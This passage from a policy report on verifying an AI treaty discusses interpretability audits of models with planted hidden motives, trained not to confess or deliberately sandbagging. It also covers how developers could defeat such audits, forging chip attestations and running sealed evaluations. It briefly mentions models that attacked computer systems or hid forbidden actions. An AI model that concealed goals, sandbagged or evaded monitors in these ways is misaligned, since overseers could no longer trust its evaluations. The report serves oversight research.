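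Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran the audit again without the training data. An AI agent with the text-writing tool identified the hidden motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without that tool, the agent succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools. This large improvement came from the model's activity alone, but at least 85 per cent of audits with the tool still missed the motive.

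AuditBench, from February 2026, covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in a Llama model in two ways, once with documents about the behaviour and once with demonstrations of it. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a weaker method and once with a stronger one, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

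The overall success rates don't favour the deeper inspection:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Uses internal activity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Conversations collected by an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Many trials in which the model had to continue an answer begun for it | No | 51.6% |
| Many trials in which the model wrote the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
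| Many trials in which the model continued plain text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Answers produced while pushing the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools work by giving the model unusual inputs, not by reading its activations. They still require control over the raw text going into the model, which a public chat service may not allow.

The results for the other internal tools depended on the model's training. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned from demonstrations, they made almost no difference. After the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three to four points compared with chat alone. The hardest models to audit were those that had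 learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On these, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Inspection could help a great deal in individual cases. One group of models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found it in one of 16 runs using chat and in eight using a sparse autoencoder, because features related to regulation gave it an idea of what to ask. It did better still with two of the tools that supply unusual inputs, finding the bias in 15 runs with each.

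Some of the failures occurred because the investigating agent didn't follow up on the evidence it had. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same evidence. The low scores therefore partly reflect the limits of an agent that is now out of date.

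### When the developer wants the model to pass

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, comes closer to the situation in a treaty because one team was trying to beat the other. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The opposing team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had a weaker model for comparison, which it knew was not sandbagging, and 160 hours of work to examine transcripts, try different prompts and use probes.

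The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three innocent models, whose creators had given them odd but harmless habits. The probes did better than the methods that relied on the models' answers and correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the harmless habits triggered them too, and the investigators had no good way to tell which flags to trust. A study of five models and one team of investigators can't give a general error rate, but it shows how badly an audit can go when the developer has prepared for it.

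In a second phase, the investigators had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training each sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored its full performance. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that the kind of sandbagging they planted may be easier to remove than sandbagging that develops in other ways.

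If the treaty limits what a model can do, the parties could agree to measure its score after a little training on the test. The verifier would not need to determine whether the model was concealing anything, and a low score would be easier to interpret because it would be less likely to reflect hidden ability. However, a rival would have to be allowed to train the model on dangerous tasks, which is much more access than most developers would permit today.

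A state could spend far more than the British team's few researchers and, unlike them, could practise against every published auditing tool before submitting its model. AuditBench trained its models to resist confession, not to defeat tools that read activations, but several of those tools still did worse. Verifiers might keep some tools secret, but they would then have to run them on the prover's model without revealing how they work. Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, a developer can plant some hidden behaviours that no efficient test can find.

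It is also unclear how far results from planted traits apply to models whose faults arose in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted traits are easier to find, since narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activity. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found an effect that would make them harder to find. Planting a trait often damages a model's general knowledge or conversation, and the logit lens works less well on damaged models. Across 19 models, the lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. An auditor who claimed a 58 per cent detection rate based on AuditBench could be too optimistic or too pessimistic about a real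 model, and at present has no way of knowing which.

### Less ambitious goals

Interpretability researchers originally hoped to break a model into understandable parts and explain how those parts produced everything it did. This might have allowed them to show that a model contained no hidden behaviour, which would have been very useful for arms control. Anthropic's team pursued that aim for years, but in December 2026 Lindsey reported that its priorities had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes that change as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems.

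Both teams remain interested in looking inside models. Lindsey says the need is growing, because models do more reasoning that they don't write down and because some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have improved enough for Anthropic to base some of its working monitors on them, but Lindsey reports that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

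Anthropic made that judgement about its own models, for which it has the weights, the training data and good reason to want the truth. A treaty verifier would probably have less access and might face a developer working against it. The practical tools are also better at finding problems than at ruling them out, so a clean result would be weaker evidence than the full explanation that researchers once hoped for.

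### False accusations

Even a much more accurate audit would produce many false accusations if violations were rare. In a hypothetical case, two states submit 1,000 models, 5 of which break the agreement. The audit catches 95 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other models, which is far better than anything in the blind studies. It would flag about 5 violators (0.95 × 5 = 4.75) and about 10 innocent models (0.01 × 995 = 9.95), so roughly two in three accusations would be false.

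The figures get worse if developers train their models to pass the audit. If the detection rate falls to 20 per cent and the false alarms stay the same, the audit flags one real violator along with the 10 innocent models. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the audit would also miss more violators.

A second audit helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and auditors apply it only to the 15 or so flagged models. It would confirm about 4.5 violators and, on average, 0.1 innocent models, so nearly 98 per cent of the remaining accusations would be right. But two tools that read the same activations may well make the same mistakes. If the second audit flags half of the innocent models for the same reason the first did, about 5 of them remain under suspicion, and an accusation is again more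 likely to be false than true. In the British study, harmless habits caused shared errors of this kind, both in the probes and among people who read the answers.

### What an alarm could justify

For now, an alarm from an interpretability audit could justify further questions but could not prove a breach. Anthropic already uses its interpretability tools in roughly this way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The text-writing tool's output suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, which led researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They searched the data and found the evidence there, in prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

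A treaty might let the verifier respond to an alarm by inspecting particular training records, repeating an evaluation in another form, or retesting the model after training it on a worked example. If the model then exceeded the agreed limit, the verifier could base its accusation on that result, which the other state could reproduce. The two governments would need to agree on these rights in advance and keep them narrow. In the hypothetical case above, about 10 of the 15 developers who had to open their records would have revealed information to a rival state despite having done nothing wrong.

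## How chips can attest to what they are, where they are and what they run

Evaluations and audits cover only the model that inspectors examined, and the developer could run a different one the next day. Remote attestation lets a verifier check from a distance what software a computer has loaded. Cloud companies already offer it to customers who want evidence that nobody else can read their data. The chip signs each attestation with a secret key that the manufacturer put into it, so an attestation is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer. In an agreement between the United States and China, the manufacturer will usually come from one of the two countries.

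### From a secret key to a signed report

Attestation uses digital signatures, which need a pair of matching keys. A secret private key produces the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. It is not feasible to work out the private key from the public key.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer sets a private key into the chip. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain type.
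2. When the machine starts, code built into the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the next piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the piece after it. Engineers call these fingerprints measurements, and changing a single character of the software changes them.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip adds the number to its measurements and signs the whole report. Without the random number, the prover could replay a report from a day when the machine was running permitted software.
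4. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key, the certificate with the manufacturer's public key, and the measurements against a list of approved software.

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, runs a service that checks each chip's measurements. According to Nvidia's developer site, the service compares them with "Reference Integrity Manifests", which list the values that genuine software should produce.

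These measurements normally cover the low-level software that controls the chip, not the AI model. To include the model, the approved software has to calculate a fingerprint of the weights as it loads them and add it to the report, so that it can be compared with the tested model's fingerprint. Even then, a measurement describes software only at the moment of loading. If someone later exploits a flaw in an approved program, the program may behave differently while its measurement stays the same.

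### Keeping data secret while a chip uses it

Encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt the file to use it. Whoever controls the machine can then copy the contents from memory. A secure enclave prevents this because the hardware blocks every other program, including the operating system, from reading the enclave's memory.

Nvidia has built enclaves into its data-centre chips since the Hopper generation, introduced in 2022, and calls the feature confidential computing. An AI chip works alongside an ordinary processor, which needs its own enclave. The processor's enclave first requests an attestation report from the AI chip. If the report is good, the two agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything that passes between them. The owner of the secret data sends it encrypted and releases the decryption key only after checking the reports from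 both chips.

In a test of a rival's closed model, the prover owns the building that houses the machines, so it has physical access to them. Researchers with such access have broken enclaves on commercial processors more than once, in some cases with cheap equipment. A bank that rents computers from a cloud company may accept this risk, since the company has little to gain from attacking its customers. But a state hiding a forbidden model has a lot to gain, and its engineers can practise on identical machines for as long as they like.

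An engineer who extracts a chip's private key can sign any report in that chip's name, including one about software that the chip has never run. A verifier in another country could not distinguish the forged report from a real one. The prover would have to extract the key of every chip it wanted to misreport, unless it obtained the manufacturer's signing key, which can certify any number of chips that don't exist.

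### Measuring distance by delay

A chip that can sign messages can also give evidence of where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server can be at most

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. For a reply within 5 milliseconds, the whole journey is at most 1,500 km, so the chip is at most 750 km away. Light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the figure to about 500 km. A cautious verifier would still use 750 km, because the prover might have a radio link or a newer type of hollow fibre that carries signals at nearly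 full speed.

Congested networks, indirect cables and the time the chip takes to sign all lengthen the delay, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. The prover can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip can seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

This suits American lawmakers' aim of catching chips smuggled into China. Suppose a company in Singapore has to show that its chips are still there. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds, and a reply within 5 milliseconds rules it out. The same test would prove very little in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a reply there would have to arrive in under a millisecond, including the time for signing. Using several servers helps, since the chip must be in the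 area where all their circles overlap.

Under a treaty, China's declared chips would be in China, and the verifier would want to know whether they had left their declared data centre. This would require nearby timing servers, on Chinese territory, that Chinese engineers could not tamper with. It would also require more precision than the method seems able to provide. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometres, which could contain the declared data centre and several secret ones.

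A stolen key also defeats the location check, because a computer next to the timing server can use it to reply on behalf of a chip on another continent. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the method's main security problem. They also see an advantage over sending inspectors, since the chip only has to reveal its general location and nobody has to enter the building.

### What Nvidia has built and Congress may require

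In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring its chips, which it made generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. A small program on the operator's machines sends readings such as temperature and power use to Nvidia's cloud service. These readings may also help detect smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses them, together with communication delays, to judge whether chips are where they should be. The location feature can indicate which country a chip is in, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

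On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence software mandatory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, but it gave no starting date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits. That many chips could make up a few large training clusters, but Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year.

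The service also has a gap concerning China. Converge Digest (2026) reported at the service's release that it runs on Hopper chips and the two generations after them, but a summary on daily.dev lists attestation for only the two newer generations. The H20 and H200, which Washington has at times allowed Nvidia to sell to China, are Hopper chips.

Congress may soon make some form of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga. That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative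 Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's own representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The bill would let Commerce choose inspections or assurances from companies instead of signals from the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and calls for reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly objects to the provision for "periodic" inspections because an owner who knows roughly when the inspectors are coming can move the chips out before they arrive and back in afterwards.

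By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, and that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The verification these measures offer is one-sided. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) treats the security mechanisms as conditions of an export licence, so they would apply to chips that leave the United States but not to those in American data centres. China would learn nothing from them about American compliance. Another measure heading for the defence bill would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, which would leave fewer American chips there to send attestations.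 Beijing denounced these measures as a threat to global supply chains when the Senate first moved to put them in the bill in July (Chow, 2026).

### Whose signature counts

Anyone who accepts an attestation relies on the company that made the chip. The company could keep copies of the private keys, certify machines that don't exist or build in a hidden way to read an enclave. Most customers can reasonably assume that Nvidia wouldn't risk its business by doing this, but a rival government has to consider that the US government might secretly order Nvidia to do it.

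China has already raised this objection, outside any treaty. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It gave no technical evidence of a back door. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any, and argued a few days later that adding back doors or remote "kill switches" would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit.

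Neither side could easily have settled the question. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a circuit by changing only the chemical impurities that give parts of a chip their electrical properties. Because they added no components and didn't alter the layout, the change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A company that can't prove its chip is clean can offer little more than a denial. Customers can read the program that Fleet Intelligence installs, which is open source, but that doesn't let them check the chip itself. Requiring foreign cloud companies to use the software, and passing its records to the US government, is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

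In the months after the summons, according to press reports, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 and told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. The switch is far from complete. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times, describes Chinese AI companies trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

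If China does move to its own chips, the reports the United States receives from Chinese data centres would depend on keys from Huawei or another Chinese manufacturer, and Beijing could have that company certify whatever it liked. China would likewise rely on Nvidia when checking American data centres. Keeping American chips in China might satisfy Washington that the reports were genuine, but Beijing would worry about what else the chips were sending. For now, attestation is better suited to a government checking companies than to one superpower checking another.

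### Designing a chip for both sides, or doing without one

One response is to build hardware that both states could trust. Scher and Thiergart discuss a proposal called FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, which puts a separate secure processor beside the AI chip. This processor could take snapshots of the AI chip's memory and compare them with the work the prover had declared, or restrict which other chips the AI chip connects to. An enclosure around the hardware would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The secure processor could be much simpler than an AI chip, so two states could more plausibly design and inspect it together. They would still have to verify that the factory had made what they designed.

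Cankaya recommends that researchers "strongly de-prioritize" general-purpose processors and AI chips meant to be trusted by two rival states, because hidden sabotage is too hard to rule out and nuclear arms controllers have failed for decades to agree on anything beyond very simple electronics. In Cankaya's design, each state trusts only its own computers, and the two sets of computers check each other.

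Suppose an American device in a Chinese data centre calculates a fingerprint of some data and sends the fingerprint out over an optical fibre. China doesn't trust the device, so it inserts a splitter, a piece of fused glass that copies the light, and compares the copy with its own calculation. If the two match, the visible message contains only the agreed fingerprint. The device might still hide information in the timing of its signals or in the light itself, so Chinese equipment receives each message and resends it as a new light signal, at a time China chooses. That equipment could alter the message, so a second splitter returns a copy to the American device for comparison. The only parts that both states need to trust are the splitters and a few other simple components, which each state can take apart in a laboratory.

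The arrangement can leak a little information, because an American device could give wrong answers on purpose and each mismatch could convey one bit, a yes or no. Cankaya therefore suggests that the parties agree in advance how many errors to tolerate before they investigate. The design also loses the main advantage of remote attestation, which is that nobody has to visit the data centre. It requires continuous monitoring of who enters and which devices they touch, as well as sensors to detect hidden radio or sound signals. A government that refuses to let foreign inspectors near its military computers would have to refuse this monitoring too.

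Cankaya's case for the system rests largely on speed. Cankaya requires it to use parts already on sale, take "weeks or months, not years" to deploy, and cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, preferably less than 1 per cent. These targets are not results from a working installation, and the design is a draft that still needs criticism on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but their figure excludes manufacturing and installation. New AI chips with the protections built in would probably take longest, because chips take years to develop and the old ones would remain in use after the new ones arrived.

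How much those old chips would matter depends on how fast a country's total computing power grows. If it doubled every year, the chips installed before the new ones went on sale would make up half of the total after one year and a quarter after two. In China or the United States, that quarter would still be more than enough to train a forbidden model. States that waited for better chips would therefore need another way to monitor the old ones in the meantime, or would have to agree to switch them off.

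## Testing a model without handing it over

When an outsider tests a closed model, either the developer sees the questions or the tester gets the weights, and companies usually rely on a contract to prevent misuse. Two rival states would have no court to enforce such a contract. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods were especially poor at protecting the evaluators' secrets. Questions can leak even when nobody means to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

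A secure enclave could hold both secrets at once, but enclaves were designed to protect one customer from the owner of the machine. Two parties that share an enclave also need protection from each other's software and a way to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use.

### A sealed test, step by step

Suppose China wants to test a closed American model on 200 secret hacking tasks. The United States is the prover and China is the verifier.

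1. The prover commits to its weights. It puts the file through an agreed formula, called a hash function, and gives the resulting fingerprint to the verifier. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the file or find a second file that matches it. If the prover skipped this step, it could submit a weak model and later claim that the pass belonged to a strong one.
2. The verifier commits to its tasks and scoring rules. Otherwise it could switch to harder tasks once the model had passed the first set.
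3. Both sides read and approve the software that will run. An unchecked test program could copy the weights into its output, and unchecked code from the prover could save the questions.
4. The enclave starts, and each side checks its signed report before sending anything. The report contains a temporary key that the enclave has just created, and both sides use that key to encrypt their files. Without the key in the report, the machine's owner could show them a report from a genuine enclave while collecting the files on another computer.
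5. The enclave decrypts the files, recalculates their fingerprints and stops if either one differs from the commitment. Unless it makes this comparison, the first two steps achieve nothing.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases only the result that both sides agreed on, such as the number of tasks solved, and erases the rest. If it released the full answers, the prover could work out the questions from them, and the verifier could use them to train an imitation of the model.
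7. The enclave signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model, the tasks and the software. Inspectors can then compare that fingerprint with those of the models they find in use. If they never do, the prover can take the test honestly and deploy something else.

The second step needs an extra precaution. The prover could guess millions of likely tasks, calculate their fingerprints and look for a match. The verifier therefore joins a long random number *r* to the tasks *T* before applying the hash function H, so that the commitment is

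*C* = H(*r*, *T*)

and keeps *r* from the prover. If it commits to each task separately, it can open a few of them after the test, chosen at random, to show that they were within the scope of the treaty. It can't use those tasks again.

The third step is the hardest because the software may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code, while a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This protects the questions, but hidden code could still make the model answer badly. For a treaty, the prover would have to commit to the code as well as the weights, so that any handicap it built in for the test would also affect the deployed model.

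The sixth step protects the weights well. A whole-number score from 0 to 200 can carry at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights contains 8 trillion bits, so a verifier that sneaked in a program to hide pieces of the weights in the score would still need about a trillion tests to copy the whole model. However, the verifier also loses the transcripts that testers use to see whether a model cheated or misunderstood a task. The two sides could put an automatic grader inside the enclave, or agree to release a few transcripts to both sides.

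### Trials so far

The first trial with an enclave on an AI chip took place in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, ran with staff from Anthropic and what was then Britain's AI Safety Institute. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, but transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run, and rival governments would presumably take much longer to agree.

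Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a fuller version of the procedure at Cambridge, including the later check on the model in use. They tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave ran on an ordinary processor with limited memory, so they had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight. They compared it with the same compressed model outside an enclave, and with a less compressed version on an AI chip:

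| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| AI chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The sealed test cost about 48 times as much as the ordinary one on an AI chip. Most of the difference came from running it on a processor not suited to AI, which raised the price about 22-fold, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. At 1.84 tokens per second, the sealed test takes about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, compared with about 8 minutes for the ordinary test. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on AI chips to reduce the cost to as little as five times that of the ordinary test.

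They also suggest that the parties could run the same test in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each could accept the result from the one it trusts. This would partly solve the problem of who makes the chip. China might rely on a Chinese chip and the United States on an American one. But both machines would then hold both secrets, so breaking into either machine would expose them.

On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google had run the first such test with two organisations' real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights are secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations. In the first, AVERI, an American research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts that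 the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model, covering weapons, cyber attacks and other hazards. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The technical report by Trask and colleagues doesn't give scores, prices or running times. It cites Nvidia's figure of less than 5 per cent for the computing overhead, and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

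The pilot protected commercial secrets between organisations that wanted it to succeed. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and checked the enclave's report. Some of its code remained closed to inspection, because rewriting it with public components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. AVERI's staff also decrypted and graded the model's answers themselves, so they saw far more than a score. A Chinese verifier could hardly accept code it couldn't inspect, or a test in which the developer owned the cloud and checked the enclave's report. An American developer might refuse to let a verifier read its model's answers.

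The model also fitted on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least 13 such chips just to store it. Trask and colleagues identify spreading an enclave over many chips as the next step, but the 2024 pilot's report warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. A realistic hacking test would also need the whole practice network inside the sealed environment. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data, which may help settle some of these questions.

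### Inspecting internals under seal

All of these trials used prompts and answers, and none included an interpretability audit. Trask and colleagues note that evaluators sometimes get direct access to weights so that they can read a model's activations. The enclave procedure could in principle cover this work too. To use a probe, the verifier would send its labelled passages into the enclave, where approved code would fit the probe to the model's activations. Only the error rates and the number of alarms would leave the enclave.

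The text-writing tools would be much harder to seal, because they need far more computing power and produce descriptions that a person has to read, which could reveal a great deal about the model and the text it was processing. Auditors also tend to follow up on unexpected findings, and under a sealed procedure both governments would have to approve each new piece of code.

A sealed environment could also make a developer more willing to accept a test that retrains its model to bring out hidden abilities. The verifier could have a copy trained and tested inside an enclave without seeing the weights, and the enclave could then erase the copy.

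### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust an enclave or its manufacturer. The prover runs the model on its own machines and returns the answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights, and checking it takes far less work than running the model.

Many such systems turn each step of the calculation into equations and combine these into polynomials that match only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the verifier picks a point at random from *p* possible values, the probability of missing a false calculation is at most *d*/*p*. If *d* is one billion and *p* is 2¹²⁸, this is about 3 in 10³⁰. The prover mixes in random values so that the checks don't reveal the weights.

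Zero-knowledge proofs protect the prover's secrets but not the verifier's, because the prover has to read the verifier's questions to run the model on them. Seeing the questions won't help the prover cheat with the current model, since it has already committed to the weights, but it can train its next model on them. It also learns what the verifier knows about weapons or hacking. An enclave can protect both sides' secrets.

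Zero-knowledge proofs are also slow. A 2024 method by South and colleagues can prove a model's score on a set of questions, but Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than an enclave. Another 2024 system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving one pass for each of 500 questions would take about five days, and a model with a trillion parameters is more than 75 times as large. Newer systems are probably faster, but a hacking test in which the model works for hours would involve far more calculation than 500 short questions.

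### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Commitments, signed reports and encrypted uploads all depend on cryptography that both states can trust. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, working separately, had discovered weaknesses in some of the methods that secure internet communications while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they are not new. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public and say that they don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They haven't named the affected methods or published how they found the weaknesses, and they have restricted access to the findings.

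Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked that advice to papers in which Anthropic found weaknesses in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, without breaking them in practice. The joint statement says the newly announced weaknesses are unrelated to those papers. Anthropic has nonetheless become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards in the long run.

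The Cambridge prototype used older cryptographic methods, though Schnabl and colleagues noted that a real system could use post-quantum ones. It isn't publicly known whether the weaknesses affect any method used in the trials. If the encryption failed, anyone who had recorded an upload could decrypt the weights or the questions years later. If the hash function failed, the prover might be able to make a second model with the same fingerprint as the tested one. If the signing method failed, chips with that method fixed in their hardware might need replacing.

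The companies gave their findings to the US government. Unless China has made the same discoveries, its negotiators would have to assess a sealed test knowing that Washington may be aware of flaws they haven't found. The two states could reduce this risk by choosing the methods together and using two unrelated ones for each job. For example, a pair of fingerprints from two different hash functions would still reveal a swapped file as long as one of the functions remained secure.

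### Matching the tested model to the one in use

Amodo, which is building verification hardware, gives the example of a verifier who wants to confirm that the model a company uses for its own AI research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the same code and weights in an enclave during evaluation and in service. In the Cambridge design, the enclave that serves users checks the model's fingerprint against the audit record and does not start if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score.

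Commercial services are starting to offer part of this. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how a customer can compare an enclave's signed report with published fingerprints of the provider's code, and how auditors can use public logs to check later what ran on a given day. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service. The protection isn't complete. That month, fake secrets that the security researcher HD Moore had planted in prompts exposed a breach or misuse among AI providers, and the reseller OpenRouter cut off three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves, but the secrets may have leaked elsewhere, so the incident doesn't prove that an enclave failed.

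A customer can refuse to use a service that sends no valid report, but a state hiding a forbidden model would run it on machines that send none. Inspectors would have to choose machines at random in the declared data centres and check what they were running. If a fraction *q* of the machines run an untested model, the chance of finding at least one among *n* machines is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. If 1 per cent of the machines are in violation, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. If the fraction is 0.1 per cent, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that the inspected state can't swap the model before the inspectors reach the machine, and that the inspectors' list includes every machine.

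Fingerprints also change when developers make harmless changes to a model, such as compressing it to save money or splitting it across chips. Schnabl and colleagues deal with compression by having an enclave compress the model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. They suggest testing the small version and deploying the large one. That would be unwise under a treaty that limits dangerous abilities, because the large version may be more capable. In their trial, the less compressed model scored 7.5 points higher on the knowledge test, although it could also take longer inputs.

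After a model passes its tests, the prover can change the model's behavior without altering the file that inspectors check. Some kinds of fine-tuning store what the model learns in a small separate file, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. A check of the main file alone would miss the adapter, so the signed report has to cover everything the machine loads. If the prover does alter the main weights, an enclave could measure the size of the change without revealing either version. But a small change in the weights can greatly change what a model can do, so the parties could not safely exempt small changes from retesting.

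Software around the model raises a similar problem, because better tools, or several copies working together, can make a model more capable without changing its weights. A sealed test can include the software that exists at the time, but not what the prover's engineers write later. Sealing also doesn't improve a weak test. If the tasks miss a dangerous ability, the enclave will sign a genuine pass for a dangerous model. The parties could set an expiry date on each pass and require a new test whenever the prover made a major change to the tools. For that they would need some record of what the machines did between tests.

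## Checking declared work by recording and recomputing it

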